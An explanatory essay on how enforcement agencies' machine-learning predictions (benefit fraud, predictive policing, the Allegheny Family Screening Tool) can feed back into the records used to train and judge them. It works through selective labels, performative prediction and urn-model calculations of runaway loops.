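# Feedback loops when a public agency's machine-learning predictions concern outcomes the agency itself controls

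## Background: how a prediction can shape the record it is tested on

Police forces, benefit offices, child-protection services and inspectorates have more cases than they can investigate, and many now use machine learning to choose among them. A model uses what the agency knows about a person, household or business to estimate how likely a check is to find a problem. Such an estimate is an enforcement prediction when a public agency uses it to decide whom to investigate, inspect, refuse or sanction. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) dates the first proposals for statistical prediction in criminal justice to the 1920s. Courts and parole boards now widely use methods that developed from those proposals.

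Some of these systems have done serious harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists a Dutch system for detecting childcare benefits fraud that fell disproportionately on low-income families and minorities and led to wrongful accusations. It also lists PredPol, an American crime-prediction system that disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A model can discriminate like this without any feedback, just by continuing to make the same errors. The narrower problem here is that, unlike a weather service, which doesn't affect whether it rains, an enforcement agency acts on its prediction and then writes the record used to judge whether the prediction was right.

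### One claim through the cycle

In an invented but ordinary case, a benefit office trains a model on ten years of files on claims that its staff investigated, each closed as either "irregularity found" or "no irregularity". The model's target, the outcome it learns to predict, is a recorded irregularity. A woman with irregular working hours then claims housing support. The model gives her claim a score of 0.7, above the office's threshold, partly because she has dealt with the office before. An investigator asks for eighteen months of bank statements, finds two months in which her earnings do not match her declaration, and records an irregularity. The office adds her file to the training data as a confirmed case when it next retrains the model. Her neighbour has the same hours and the same mismatch but no earlier contact with the office, and the neighbour's claim scores 0.4, so nobody investigates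 it.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes this sequence as a pipeline. A learned function takes features x and returns a prediction ŷ. A rule, usually a threshold, turns ŷ into a decision d. An outcome y follows, and the pair (x, y) may join the data for the next version of the model. The loop is closed if the decision affects any earlier stage, and open otherwise. For an agency, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a prediction changes what the agency does, the action changes the records, and the agency uses those records to train or test the model. An agency that never retrains its model still has the problem if it measures accuracy on the files that the model caused it to open.

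### Four ways an agency affects its own target

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and found five places where a decision can feed back into the machine-learning pipeline. Their scheme has to fit lenders and video platforms as well as governments. For an enforcement agency, it is more practical to classify feedback by what the agency itself does to the target. This gives four routes, which match their five loops only roughly.

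An agency sees violations only where it looks. This is the detection route, and it leaves the agency with selective labels, meaning that it knows outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on. Pagan and colleagues call this limited or partial feedback. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and police discover crime only in neighbourhoods that they patrol. Treating every unchecked case as clean records an unknown outcome as a negative one, so the benefit claimant's neighbour becomes evidence that people without a history at the office are honest. How badly this distorts the data depends on whether the records contain discovered incidents, which officials find when they are sent to look, or reported incidents, which the public brings in. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) showed in a mathematical model that discovered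 incidents can send patrols back to the same areas whatever the true crime rate, and that reports from residents weaken the effect without removing it.

In the decision route, the target is something the agency itself decides, such as refusing a payment, withdrawing a licence or removing a child from home (the outcome predicted by the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania). An official who refuses a payment because of a high score thereby produces the outcome that confirms the prediction. This would fall under what Pagan and colleagues call the outcome loop, where the decision affects the outcome before anyone observes it. In their example, though, the outcome also depends on someone other than the decision-maker. A bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely, but the borrower still has to default.

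The bank's interest rate is an example of a different route, treatment, in which the agency's action changes what people do. Inspections may deter noncompliance. Pagan and colleagues cite a model with too few inspectors to cover every site, in which incidents rise at uninspected sites and fall at the others in proportion to the attention they get. Enforcement can also cause noncompliance, if a suspended payment leads to arrears and the arrears lead to missed paperwork. Claimants who expect an investigation may stop claiming, even if they are entitled to benefits. Pagan and colleagues simulated a similar effect on a recommendation platform, where users who got no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. One of two groups that started about equal in size shrank from 504 to 89 of the 1,000 users.

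Prior arrests, referrals and sanctions are among the most natural features to give a model, but they also reflect where the agency has been active, so its past contacts with people affect their next scores. Harcourt (2015), in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, argues that in American sentencing "risk today has collapsed into prior criminal history", and that this history has itself become a proxy for race. Feeding past records back into a model need not do harm. In another of the platform simulations, the system at first underestimated one group's interests, but the error fell to about zero because new clicks kept bringing in accurate information. An enforcement record corrects errors in this way only if the agency checks people evenly and its findings are sound. Arrests fail both conditions where some groups are much more likely than others to be arrested for the same conduct.

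One file can involve all four. The claimant's earlier contact raised her score, and the agency used scores to choose whose bank statements to read. An investigator then judged two mismatched months to be an irregularity, and she might not claim again.

### Predictions that come true and warnings that fail

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use two hospital examples to distinguish the directions a feedback loop can take. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. This prediction is self-fulfilling because it helped to cause the death. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. This prediction is self-defeating, or "self-negating" in the paper's terms.

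When a prediction leads police to search one district more, they can record more drugs there even if residents are carrying exactly what they carried before. Such a prediction is self-reinforcing, because each round of records gives the agency more apparent reason for the next round of searches. An agency that has caused violations must change how it treats people, but if it has only recorded them unevenly, it can start by changing where it looks for them.

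Self-defeating predictions cause the opposite problem, because a successful intervention makes the prediction look wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then help them. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 200 students a 50% chance of failing without help, and tutoring halves that risk. Fifty students fail instead of the predicted 100, so an evaluator who compares forecast with outcome will conclude that the model overestimates the risk. A model retrained on those students will rate similar students at 25%, perhaps too low to qualify for tutoring, and the failures will return. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) makes the general point that accuracy "can be a paradoxical notion" when predictions trigger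 interventions. An inspectorate has the same difficulty when a restaurant cleans its kitchen after a warning letter, because its files don't show whether the letter prevented a violation or there was never going to be one.

### Two districts with the same violation rate

The detection route is easiest to show with numbers. Two districts each have a true violation rate of 5%. An inspectorate with capacity for 1,000 inspections carries out 800 in the first district and 200 in the second, choosing premises at random within each.

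| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 5% | 5% |
| Inspections | 800 | 200 |
| Violations recorded | 40 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 5% | 5% |

By counts, the first district looks four times worse. If the inspectorate allocates next year's inspections in proportion to this year's violations, the first district gets 40/50 of them, which is 800 again. Any other starting split would also repeat. With 600 and 400 inspections, for example, the counts would be 30 and 20, which would lead to 600 and 400 inspections the next year. The inspectorate could not tell from the counts that its allocation was arbitrary.

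Dividing by the number of inspections gives the hit rate, the share of checked cases in which the agency records a violation. Here it averages 5% in both districts, so the apparent difference between them disappears. With only 200 inspections, though, chance will put the second district's hit rate anywhere from about 2% to 8% in most years. This is reason enough for an agency to stop training on raw counts. The correction also depends on choosing premises at random. Where officials pick the most suspicious cases, the hit rate will usually be well above the true rate, and by different amounts in different places.

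Comparing hit rates also does not correct for the other three routes. If inspectors who know that the first district is "high risk" write up borderline faults there and let them pass elsewhere, its hit rate might climb to 8% even though its kitchens are no dirtier than anyone else's. The division is correct, but the numerator depends on what inspectors choose to record. Treatment can also distort the comparison. If heavy inspection has reduced violations in the first district from 9% to 5%, equal hit rates conceal a real difference that would reappear once the inspectors left. To see the effect of history, suppose each district has 1,000 premises and no inspector visits the same one twice. After one year, 4% of premises in the first district have a recorded violation, against 1% in the second. A model that takes prior violations as an input will score the first district's businesses higher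 on average, even though the hit rates are equal.

### The same worry before machine learning

Bernard Harcourt, a law professor, based his case against statistical profiling in *Against Prediction* (2007) on this kind of reasoning. Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* retells its central example. A city of a million people has a minority of 200,000 who offend at a rate of 8% and a majority who offend at 6%. If police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 640 offenders, a quarter of them from the minority, which matches its share of offenders. If they concentrate on the minority, they catch 680, of whom 47% are from the minority. The totals imply that 4,000 of these searches are of the minority, a fifth of the population. If the police then used the 47% figure to set the minority's share of the next 10,000 searches, its share of those caught would rise to about 54%,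 even though nobody's behaviour had changed. Harcourt called this growing disproportion the ratchet effect.

The book makes two further criticisms. One is that reliance on prediction distorts a society's sense of just punishment. The other is that profiling can increase total crime, because people who face fewer searches may offend more, and the majority is larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that profiling cuts the minority's offending rate to 7% and lets the majority's rise to 6.5%. The hit rate rises, with police catching 670 people, more than under random searches, but the number of offenders in the city also rises, from 64,000 to 66,000. Whether this happens depends on how strongly each group responds to policing. Shalizi observed in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, a review from the year the book came out, that nobody knew those responses and that advocates of profiling had not tried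 to find out. That leaves the case for profiling unproven, but it does not show that profiling raises crime in any actual city.

Barnes (2008), in *Against Judgment*, made the best objection to the ratchet. He argued that it works only if police rely slavishly on data they ought to know are skewed. Officers could stop it by allowing for the bias or, better, by drawing an unbiased sample, so the fault lies with poor use of prediction and not with prediction itself. Barnes's logic seems right. Harcourt accepted that the ratchet does not fit fully rational behaviour, and wrote that only random sampling gives offending rates that can be compared between groups. But the objection is less reassuring about software than about police officers, because a model that an agency retrains every few months on its own case files will rely on skewed data until somebody builds in a correction.

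### Performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts the 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately by Herbert Simon, that a forecast can change the outcome and still be correct. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the prediction equals the outcome it brings about.

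Machine learning took up the idea in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave performative prediction its name and its mathematics. The term covers any prediction that changes the outcome it predicts or the data later drawn from the world. In place of one fixed body of data there is a distribution D(θ) that depends on θ, the parameters of the model in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected error on the data that θ* itself generates:

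Risk(θ*, D(θ*)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ*)) for every θ.

An agency can easily check whether its model is at a stable point by collecting fresh data, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does better. But passing this check is weak evidence that the model is good, because a different model, in use, might have generated different data and made smaller errors on them. The agency cannot learn this from the present model's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, and the comparison fits the inspectorate that divides its visits 800 to 200 by last year's counts.

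They also point out that a model's measured error can fall in two ways. The model can learn to fit existing conditions better, or its use can move the world towards conditions that are easier to predict, which they call steering. If an office's model predicts whether a payment will be refused, and staff refuse every payment it scores above 0.7, the model could reach near-perfect accuracy by steering alone. Predictions can also shape outcomes and still be well calibrated (of the cases scored at 30%, about 30% turn out positive). *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that such predictions can always be found efficiently, and warns that they are not always desirable.

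The literature is now sizeable, and most of it is about finding stable or optimal models. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort its methods by how much the user knows about D. A user who knows D well enough to simulate it can train a model without experimenting on the public. An enforcement agency will seldom know that much, since its D includes the habits of its own officials as well as the reactions of the people they investigate. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners still lacked a straightforward way to judge how serious the effect is in a given use, so they proposed a matrix of strength against impact. The running examples in both surveys are loans, graduation, traffic and hospital care rather than enforcement. In those examples the outcome, such as whether a borrower repays or a patient survives, is a fact separate from the institution's records. An agency that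 trains a model on its own refusals or removals has no such separate outcome in its data.

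## Checking whether the model predicts the agency's own decisions

An agency can find most of this problem before anyone fits a model. It needs a list of the records it plans to use and someone who knows how staff produce them. For the target, then for each input, the designer asks who creates the record, whether the score can influence that person, and whether a case nobody checked could ever get the record. If the score can influence that person, a prediction may help produce the record that confirms it. If an unchecked case can never get the record, the agency has selective labels.

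A score can influence an official who never sees it, because it may have selected the cases the official works on and led a colleague to collect the evidence in them. The designer should also trace a sample of records, because entries in the same database field can come from different sources. In the invented benefit office, "irregularity found" might come from an investigator in some files and from an automatic comparison with tax records in others. If the office runs that comparison on every claim, the irregularities the comparison finds do not depend on the score, and the office could train the model on those alone.

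| Target | Who creates the record | Can the score influence that person? | Could an unchecked case get the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | A police officer | Yes, if scores decide where officers go or whom they stop | Sometimes, when a member of the public reports a crime |
| Refused payment | A benefit official | Yes, directly if the official sees the score | Only if ordinary processing can also end in refusal |
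| Substantiated neglect | A child-protection investigator | Yes, through the choice of whom to investigate, and directly if the investigator sees the score | No |
| Foster placement | A judge, usually at the agency's request | Indirectly, through the investigation and the evidence it produces | Only if a later report or an emergency brings the family back |
| Hospital injury | A doctor or hospital coder | Seldom | Yes, if the agency can link the hospital's records to its own |

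Hospital injury does best on the three questions, although the agency can still affect it. Caseworkers who remove a child or arrange help may prevent the injury, which makes the prediction self-defeating. The three questions concern how records arise, so they do not catch this treatment effect. The designer has to ask separately whether the agency's action changes the event itself.

### The targets of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

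Foster placement is the hardest of the five to judge. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, one of the most closely studied tools in this field, predicts it. Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. State law requires an investigation of any report of abuse or severe neglect, so staff have discretion only over less serious reports. Between April 2010 and May 2016, they "screened out" 52% of these, closing them without a formal investigation.

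The training data consist of 76,964 records, one for each child in each referral, according to *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). The records come from 36,840 referrals about 47,305 children, though the county usually describes them as nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. About 800 features describe the people in a referral, including the parents and the alleged perpetrator. They cover earlier referrals and foster placements, jail bookings, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and treatment for mental illness or addiction. The first placement model used 71 of them. None describes what the caller alleged, because the developers wanted to add the family's longer history to what the screener had just heard.

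Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) acknowledges that the choice of target was awkward, because measuring a child's underlying risk would require referrals after which nobody intervened. Researchers who predict hospital readmission can study patients who got no follow-up care, but child protection has no such data. The developers rejected substantiated neglect as a target because it had no meaningful definition for less serious reports. They also rejected deaths and near-deaths as too rare, since only 21 children died or nearly died more than 50 days after an earlier referral.

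That left two outcomes, each over two years. One model predicted whether someone would report a child again if staff screened the child out, and the other predicted whether a child would enter foster care if screened in. Each model therefore compared only children about whom staff had made the same screening decision.

Later versions of the tool dropped re-referral and predict only removal. County leaders never liked re-referral, according to Chouldechova and colleagues, and a county review found it a poor guide to whether a report deserved investigation, because people report families for many reasons that do not call for child protection. There was also a technical problem, because the pattern of calls changed after the period the training data covered. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania had widened the group of professionals who must report suspected abuse.

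The tool turns each child's estimated probability into a score from 1 to 20, with about 5% of the reference group at each step. A score of 20 therefore puts a child in the top 5%, and fewer than half of the children with that score are removed within two years. The household gets the highest score of any child in it. In the first version, a placement score of 18 or more made the call a "mandatory screen-in", though supervisors could override this and did so in nearly a quarter of cases.

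The rule now covers both high and low scores. As Allegheny County DHS described it in April 2024, the software defaults to "investigate" when a household scores 18 to 20 and has a child under 16, and to "screen out" when a household scores 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. In these cases staff see the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the score. Supervisors can change either default, and the county reports that they regularly do.

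### What the critics object to

*The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, contains the most detailed technical criticism. The auditors obtained the county's anonymised data and the model's weights, and retrained the model with different inputs. They object that the tool "predicts future agency actions". They argue that because the tool also helps decide who gets investigated, its accuracy at predicting removals is not a valid measure of whether it is right about families.

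A second criticism is that the inputs to such tools oversample the poor. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) attributes this argument to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and the ACLU audit supports it. A parent who gets addiction treatment from a public programme leaves a record in the county's data, while one who pays a private clinic probably does not. Some features record whether a person has *ever* been in a system, so the family cannot remove them. Among referred households, 97% of those with a Black member and 80% of the others had at least one such feature for public benefits. For the county jail, the shares were 65% and 40%. The auditors also found people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of behavioural-health services. That record raised the score by up to three points.

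Asking the same three questions about the inputs as about the target reveals two different faults. The police create jail bookings, the hotline score cannot influence the police, and a family that the county has never investigated can have a booking. Using jail bookings may carry unequal policing into child protection, which is a serious objection, but it does not create a loop through the county's own decisions. Using a validated finding from an earlier investigation does create one, because an investigator makes the finding, only an investigated family can have it, and a high score makes an investigation more likely. If the finding then raises the family's next score, the county's earlier decision to investigate makes another investigation more likely.

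The 2017 report lists six inputs of this general kind, covering the family's earlier referrals, findings, services and placements. It also lists sixteen on public benefits and five on juvenile probation. Earlier referrals are a mixed case because outsiders make the calls, but contact with an agency can expose a family to more people who might report them. Veale (2019), in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling*, raised this concern about a separate county model for offering voluntary help to new parents, and recommended that the county monitor whether the people selected ended up with more data on file.

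The choice of target also affects what counts as racial bias in the model. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a close copy of the original version on children whom staff had screened in. Among children who scored 20, 50% of Black children and 30% of White children entered foster care. The developers concluded that the model overestimated risk for White children relative to Black children, and said that they might adjust the scores by group. The adjustment makes sense if removal reflects danger equally well in both groups. But if caseworkers and courts are more likely to remove Black children in the same circumstances, the adjustment would build that disparity into the scores. Researchers cannot tell from placement records which explanation is correct. The developers acknowledged that differences in reporting, screening and investigation could make placement a better proxy for maltreatment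 in some groups than in others.

### How far the county's replies go

The county's 2024 account defines the target as a safety problem so significant that a judge will order the child's removal. A judge is independent of the agency and can stop a caseworker from removing a child on thin evidence. This answers part of the objection, because it makes false positives in the data less likely. It does not help with families whom nobody investigated, because judges rule only on cases that come to court. A dangerous home that the hotline screened out, and that nobody reported again, will never appear in the data as a removal. Even in cases that do reach court, most of the evidence presumably comes from the agency.

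The developers' defence rests more on the separation of staff. They chose placement as the outcome to predict partly because hotline workers do not decide it, and so could not get "trapped in a feedback loop" by confirming the model's recommendations. The county also withholds the score from investigators and caseworkers. This is a good answer to the concern that the score influences placement decisions. It is a weaker answer to the concern that the score influences which cases are detected, since investigators see only the families the hotline refers to them. Investigators may also know much of the history that produced the score, and if they give it weight when they recommend removal, the model will learn that habit as though it were a fact about the families.

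Placement can follow screening by as much as two years, but this delay may be a limited safeguard because the tool may play a part in several decisions before placement. In the county's historical data, 45% of the children whom staff had screened in were the subject of another report within two years. Today, each new report of a less serious kind would produce a new score and another possible investigation.

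Within two years, 13% of children screened in for investigation had entered foster care, compared with 5% of those screened out. Hotline workers presumably screened in children from more dangerous homes, which would explain some of the gap even if investigations had no effect. Investigations may also have caused some of the gap by putting a caseworker in the house, but these two percentages cannot show how much.

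The developers trained and tested the placement model only on the 46,503 records of children whom staff had screened in, which avoided the crudest mistake of treating every uninvestigated child as safe. But the hotline also uses the tool on children whom staff go on to screen out, and the developers had no comparable outcome for about 30,000 of these records. In a preliminary analysis, the models still performed well on some screened-out children who were soon reported again and then investigated. This is mildly reassuring, though children who are reported again so soon may differ from those who are not.

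The county has a stronger argument when it says re-referral was a worse proxy. A second call may mean very little, while the removal of a child is at least a sign that several people took the danger seriously. Yet re-referral does better on all three audit questions. Someone outside the agency makes the call, that person does not know the score, and a re-referral can be recorded without any investigation, as it was for 53% of screened-out children. By dropping re-referral, the county accepted more dependence on its own decisions in return for an outcome closer to serious harm. That may well have been right, but it would show only that placement is a better target than re-referral, which could still leave it a poor one.

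Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) defends the tool but calls placement only a proxy for harm. It bases its case on the higher rate of hospital injuries among children with high scores. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, told StateScoop that the data contain biases, but that the tool helps staff make less biased decisions than instinct alone. Even if both arguments are right, placement still depends on the agency, so the tool could improve its users' decisions and still partly reproduce those of their colleagues.

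### Federal support for more tools

According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county still uses the tool and helps other places assess and design their own. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado had introduced similar systems by 2024. In 2026 the US government began promoting such systems nationally.

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) is the part of the US health department that oversees child welfare funding. In a March 2026 issue brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, ACF argued that the manual questionnaires most agencies use are slow and have "minimal predictive accuracy". It recommended automated models that use information already in an agency's case management system, and cited randomised trials and other studies as evidence that such tools could improve safety and reduce disparities.

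ACF offered $6 million for pilot projects, and Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) noted that these tools had drawn criticism over surveillance and bias. In August, the awards went to eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma, according to OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026). Indiana expected roughly $600,000, according to Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). States don't have to wait for another round of grants, because the federal government will already pay half of a state's qualifying costs for predictive risk modelling, Fox-Sowell reported in StateScoop.

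The brief lists uses well beyond the hotline, including supervising active investigations and monitoring families whose children remain at home. If an agency predicted foster placement and used the score in these ways, it would give the score to the people who help decide on placement, or to their supervisors, and lose the separation of staff that Allegheny's developers relied on. A state could copy the Pennsylvania model's target and inputs exactly and still create a much stronger loop, because the person reading the score would be different. Case management data also consist largely of the agency's earlier dealings with families, so auditing the inputs matters at least as much as auditing the target.

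### What other designs would cost

An agency that is unhappy with the results of these checks could switch to a target that someone else records. For child protection, the obvious candidate is hospital injury, and Allegheny's figures suggest how much this would shrink the sample. If the 13% placement rate holds for the 46,503 screened-in records, about 6,000 of them ended in foster care. The developers linked children in the county's referrals to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Of 64,371 children, about a quarter had been there at least once over nearly fourteen years. Among children with a referral in the previous two years, the developers found 433 cases of physical assault and only 13 of injury through abandonment or neglect. They had to discard 19% of the hospital records, which lacked a diagnosis or an admission time, and a child who went to a different hospital would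 appear uninjured in the data.

The county used the hospital records only to check the placement model, so the 2017 report gives no accuracy figure for a model that predicts injury directly. Such a model would probably be less stable with so few cases, and it would miss forms of neglect that seldom send a child to hospital. Hospital records are also not wholly separate from referrals, because doctors report suspected abuse. For this reason, the researchers left out any referral made in the 30 days after a hospital visit.

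It is easier to argue that an agency ought to prevent a rarer but more serious harm, and New York City's child-protection agency has built a model around severe harm. But one medium-sized county had only 21 later deaths and near-deaths, too few to estimate a model's 71 weights reliably. An agency could pool data with its neighbours or wait many years for more cases, but reporting laws and local practice differ between places and change over time. It can still use the cases it has as a partial test of a model trained on a different outcome. Allegheny's mandatory screen-in group included 24% of all referrals and 60 of the 123 referrals that involved a child with a fatal or near-fatal incident at any time. This result looks better than it should, because some of the incidents happened before the referral or at the same time, and might have led to records that raised the score.

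Removing inputs does not shrink the sample, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Accuracy is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which for this model is the chance that a child who later entered foster care had a higher score than a child who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ACLU auditors started from an AUC of 0.739. Removing either the juvenile probation data or the "ever in" features lowered it to 0.737, and removing both, along with the behavioural-health data, lowered it by less than 0.01. Similarly, the county left race out of its first model, where the AUC was 0.76 without race and 0.77 with it.

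Leaving race out of the model narrowed the county's racial gap. With race included, the share of Black children in the mandatory group was 3.76 times their share in the low-risk group, and without it the ratio was 2.66. A gap remained because other inputs carry some of the same information. The auditors' changes also had a modest effect on disparities. In households with five or more people on the referral, removing the "ever in" features reduced the difference in recommended investigations between Black and other households from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

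These experiments do not show how much less accurately the model would predict removal without the inputs that matter most for feedback. The auditors did not drop earlier child-protection findings and placements, which may predict removal much better than a jail booking does. A designer should run that test but interpret the result carefully. If staff remove children partly because of their history, a model without that history will score worse at predicting removal even if it is just as good at finding children in danger, so the drop in AUC can overstate what is lost.

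The last option is to use no model. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who reviewed the ethics of the tool for the county, reasonably argued that its errors have to be compared with those of the alternatives, since staff will make these decisions either way. Reading the full history of everyone in a call can take hours, and Allegheny's hotline staff make more than 80 decisions a day. The county says that before it had the tool, staff screened out one in four of the highest-risk cases and screened in almost half of the lowest-risk ones. But "risk" here is the model's own score, which estimates the chance of removal, so the comparison shows that staff disagreed with the model but not who was right.

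A comparison from California is more useful. Researchers took the 7% of children whom a predictive model rated most at risk and an equally large group chosen with a manual questionnaire. In the model's group, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% in the questionnaire group. The same doubt applies to these figures, since they too count removals. But 29.5% of the model's group also had three further referrals, compared with 12.7% of the other group, and those reports come at least partly from outside the agency. An agency thinking of going without a model should look for evidence like these referrals before it decides. If it cannot find any outcome that its own staff did not create, it has no good way to show that a model would do better than its staff, and it could instead spend the money on giving hotline workers quicker access to the records.

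## Calculating whether a loop will distort the predictions

An agency can use the three audit questions to learn that a feedback loop is possible, but not how much it will shift the predictions. Most attempts to calculate the size of this shift concern police patrols. The best known is a simulation in *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which applied the PredPol crime-prediction system to drug-crime records from Oakland, California.

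PredPol divides a city into squares 500 feet wide and flags the ones where it predicts the most crime, so that officers can patrol them. Its founders published the algorithm, which they had adapted from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted crime rate in a square at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's background rate and the sum runs over the earlier crimes recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the prediction by θω, and the increase then fades, faster if ω is large. The formula has no term for how the police learned of a crime, so an arrest during an extra patrol raises the prediction as much as a call from a resident.

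To estimate drug use without police data, Lum and Isaac combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and on low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it flagged the places where Black people lived at about twice the rate for White people, although survey estimates of drug use were about equal for the two groups.

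That result includes no feedback, because nobody in Oakland was patrolling by these predictions. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the recorded crimes by 20% in each square the algorithm had flagged and fed the extra crimes into the next day's prediction. The gap between the predicted rates in flagged and unflagged squares then grew steadily wider than in the run without extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows how extra discoveries would affect the predictions, but not how many extra crimes police would discover.

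### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues simplified the problem enough for a designer to solve it on paper. In their version, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the patrol discovers an incident, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. The proportion of red balls is therefore both the model's prediction and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

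Suppose first that a patrol has the same probability λ of finding an incident in either area. With n_A red balls and n_B black ones in the urn, the chance of adding a red ball that day is λ·n_A/(n_A + n_B), and the chance of adding a black one is λ·n_B/(n_A + n_B). New records therefore tend to arrive in the same proportion as the old ones, whatever the value of λ. The split between red and black varies randomly, but by less and less as the urn fills, until it settles, with no tendency towards half and half.

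The share the urn settles at is a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls. Its density on the range from 0 to 1 is proportional to x^(n_A − 1)·(1 − x)^(n_B − 1). If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely. If the inspectorate with 40 recorded violations in one district and 10 in the other chose districts this way, it would end up sending between 68% and 90% of its inspections to the first district in about 95% of cases, although the correct share is 50%. Starting with 4,000 and 1,000 records would hold the share to within about a point of 80%, so a longer history makes the arbitrary split more durable but no more accurate.

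Now let the rates differ. When the officer adds a ball, the chance that it is red is

n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B).

If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and both areas start with the same number of balls, A supplies 47.6% of the new records at first. That is also the share of patrols A should get under Ensign and colleagues' standard, which matches each area's share of the patrols to its share of the crime. But once A holds 47.6% of the balls, it gets 47.6% of the patrols, and its lower crime rate reduces its share of new records to 45.2%. A's share of the new records is always smaller than its share of the old ones, so its share keeps falling until every patrol goes to B. This is a runaway loop, a feedback loop in which the error grows with each round and the predictions don't settle near the true rates.

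That result describes the end of the process, but a designer also needs to know how long it takes. Ignoring chance, B's records grow in proportion to A's raised to the power λ_B/λ_A, here 1.1. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, B's share passes the correct value at about 540 balls in total, reaches 60% at about 14,000, and reaches 90% only after trillions, more than any police force will ever record. With rates of 10% and 20%, B's share would reach 90% at 9,000 balls.

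Old records slow the loop down because they outweigh the new ones. If the agency kept only 200 records and replaced an old one each time it added a new one, B would reach 90% after roughly 5,000 new records, even with rates of 10% and 11%. Agencies often have good reason to train on recent data, since laws and habits change, but a short training window can turn a loop that is harmless in practice into one that matters within a few years. Ensign and colleagues included the removal of old records in their simulations by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per round.

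### Adding reports from the public

Police also learn of incidents in places they are not patrolling, because people call them. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which a patrol discovers incidents in each area, and r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them. Discovered incidents are weighted by w_d and reported incidents by w_r, where w_d + w_r = 1. A day when the officer visits A adds w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A to A's records and w_r·r_B to B's. A day in B adds w_r·r_A to A's records and w_d·d_B + w_r·r_B to B's.

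If x is A's long-run share, the officer spends a fraction x of all days there. The average day then adds

- x·w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A to A's records, and
- x·w_d·d_A + (1 − x)·w_d·d_B + w_r·(r_A + r_B) to the records of both areas together.

The share stops moving when the first quantity is x times the second. Collecting the terms gives

D·x² − (D + R)·x + w_r·r_A = 0,

with D = w_d·(d_B − d_A) and R = w_r·(r_A + r_B). D measures how far the two areas differ in discovered incidents, and R is the total flow of reports.

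Ensign and colleagues tried this on the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. They gave both kinds of record equal weight and assumed that both followed the true rates. D is then −0.435, R is 3.255 and w_r·r_A is 1.845, so the equation becomes

−0.435x² − 2.82x + 1.845 = 0.

Its solutions are 0.599 and −7.08. A share of patrols cannot be negative, so A ends up with 59.9% of them, compared with a true share of 56.7%. With discovered incidents alone, A would have ended up with 100%. Reports from the public cut the error from 43 percentage points to 3.

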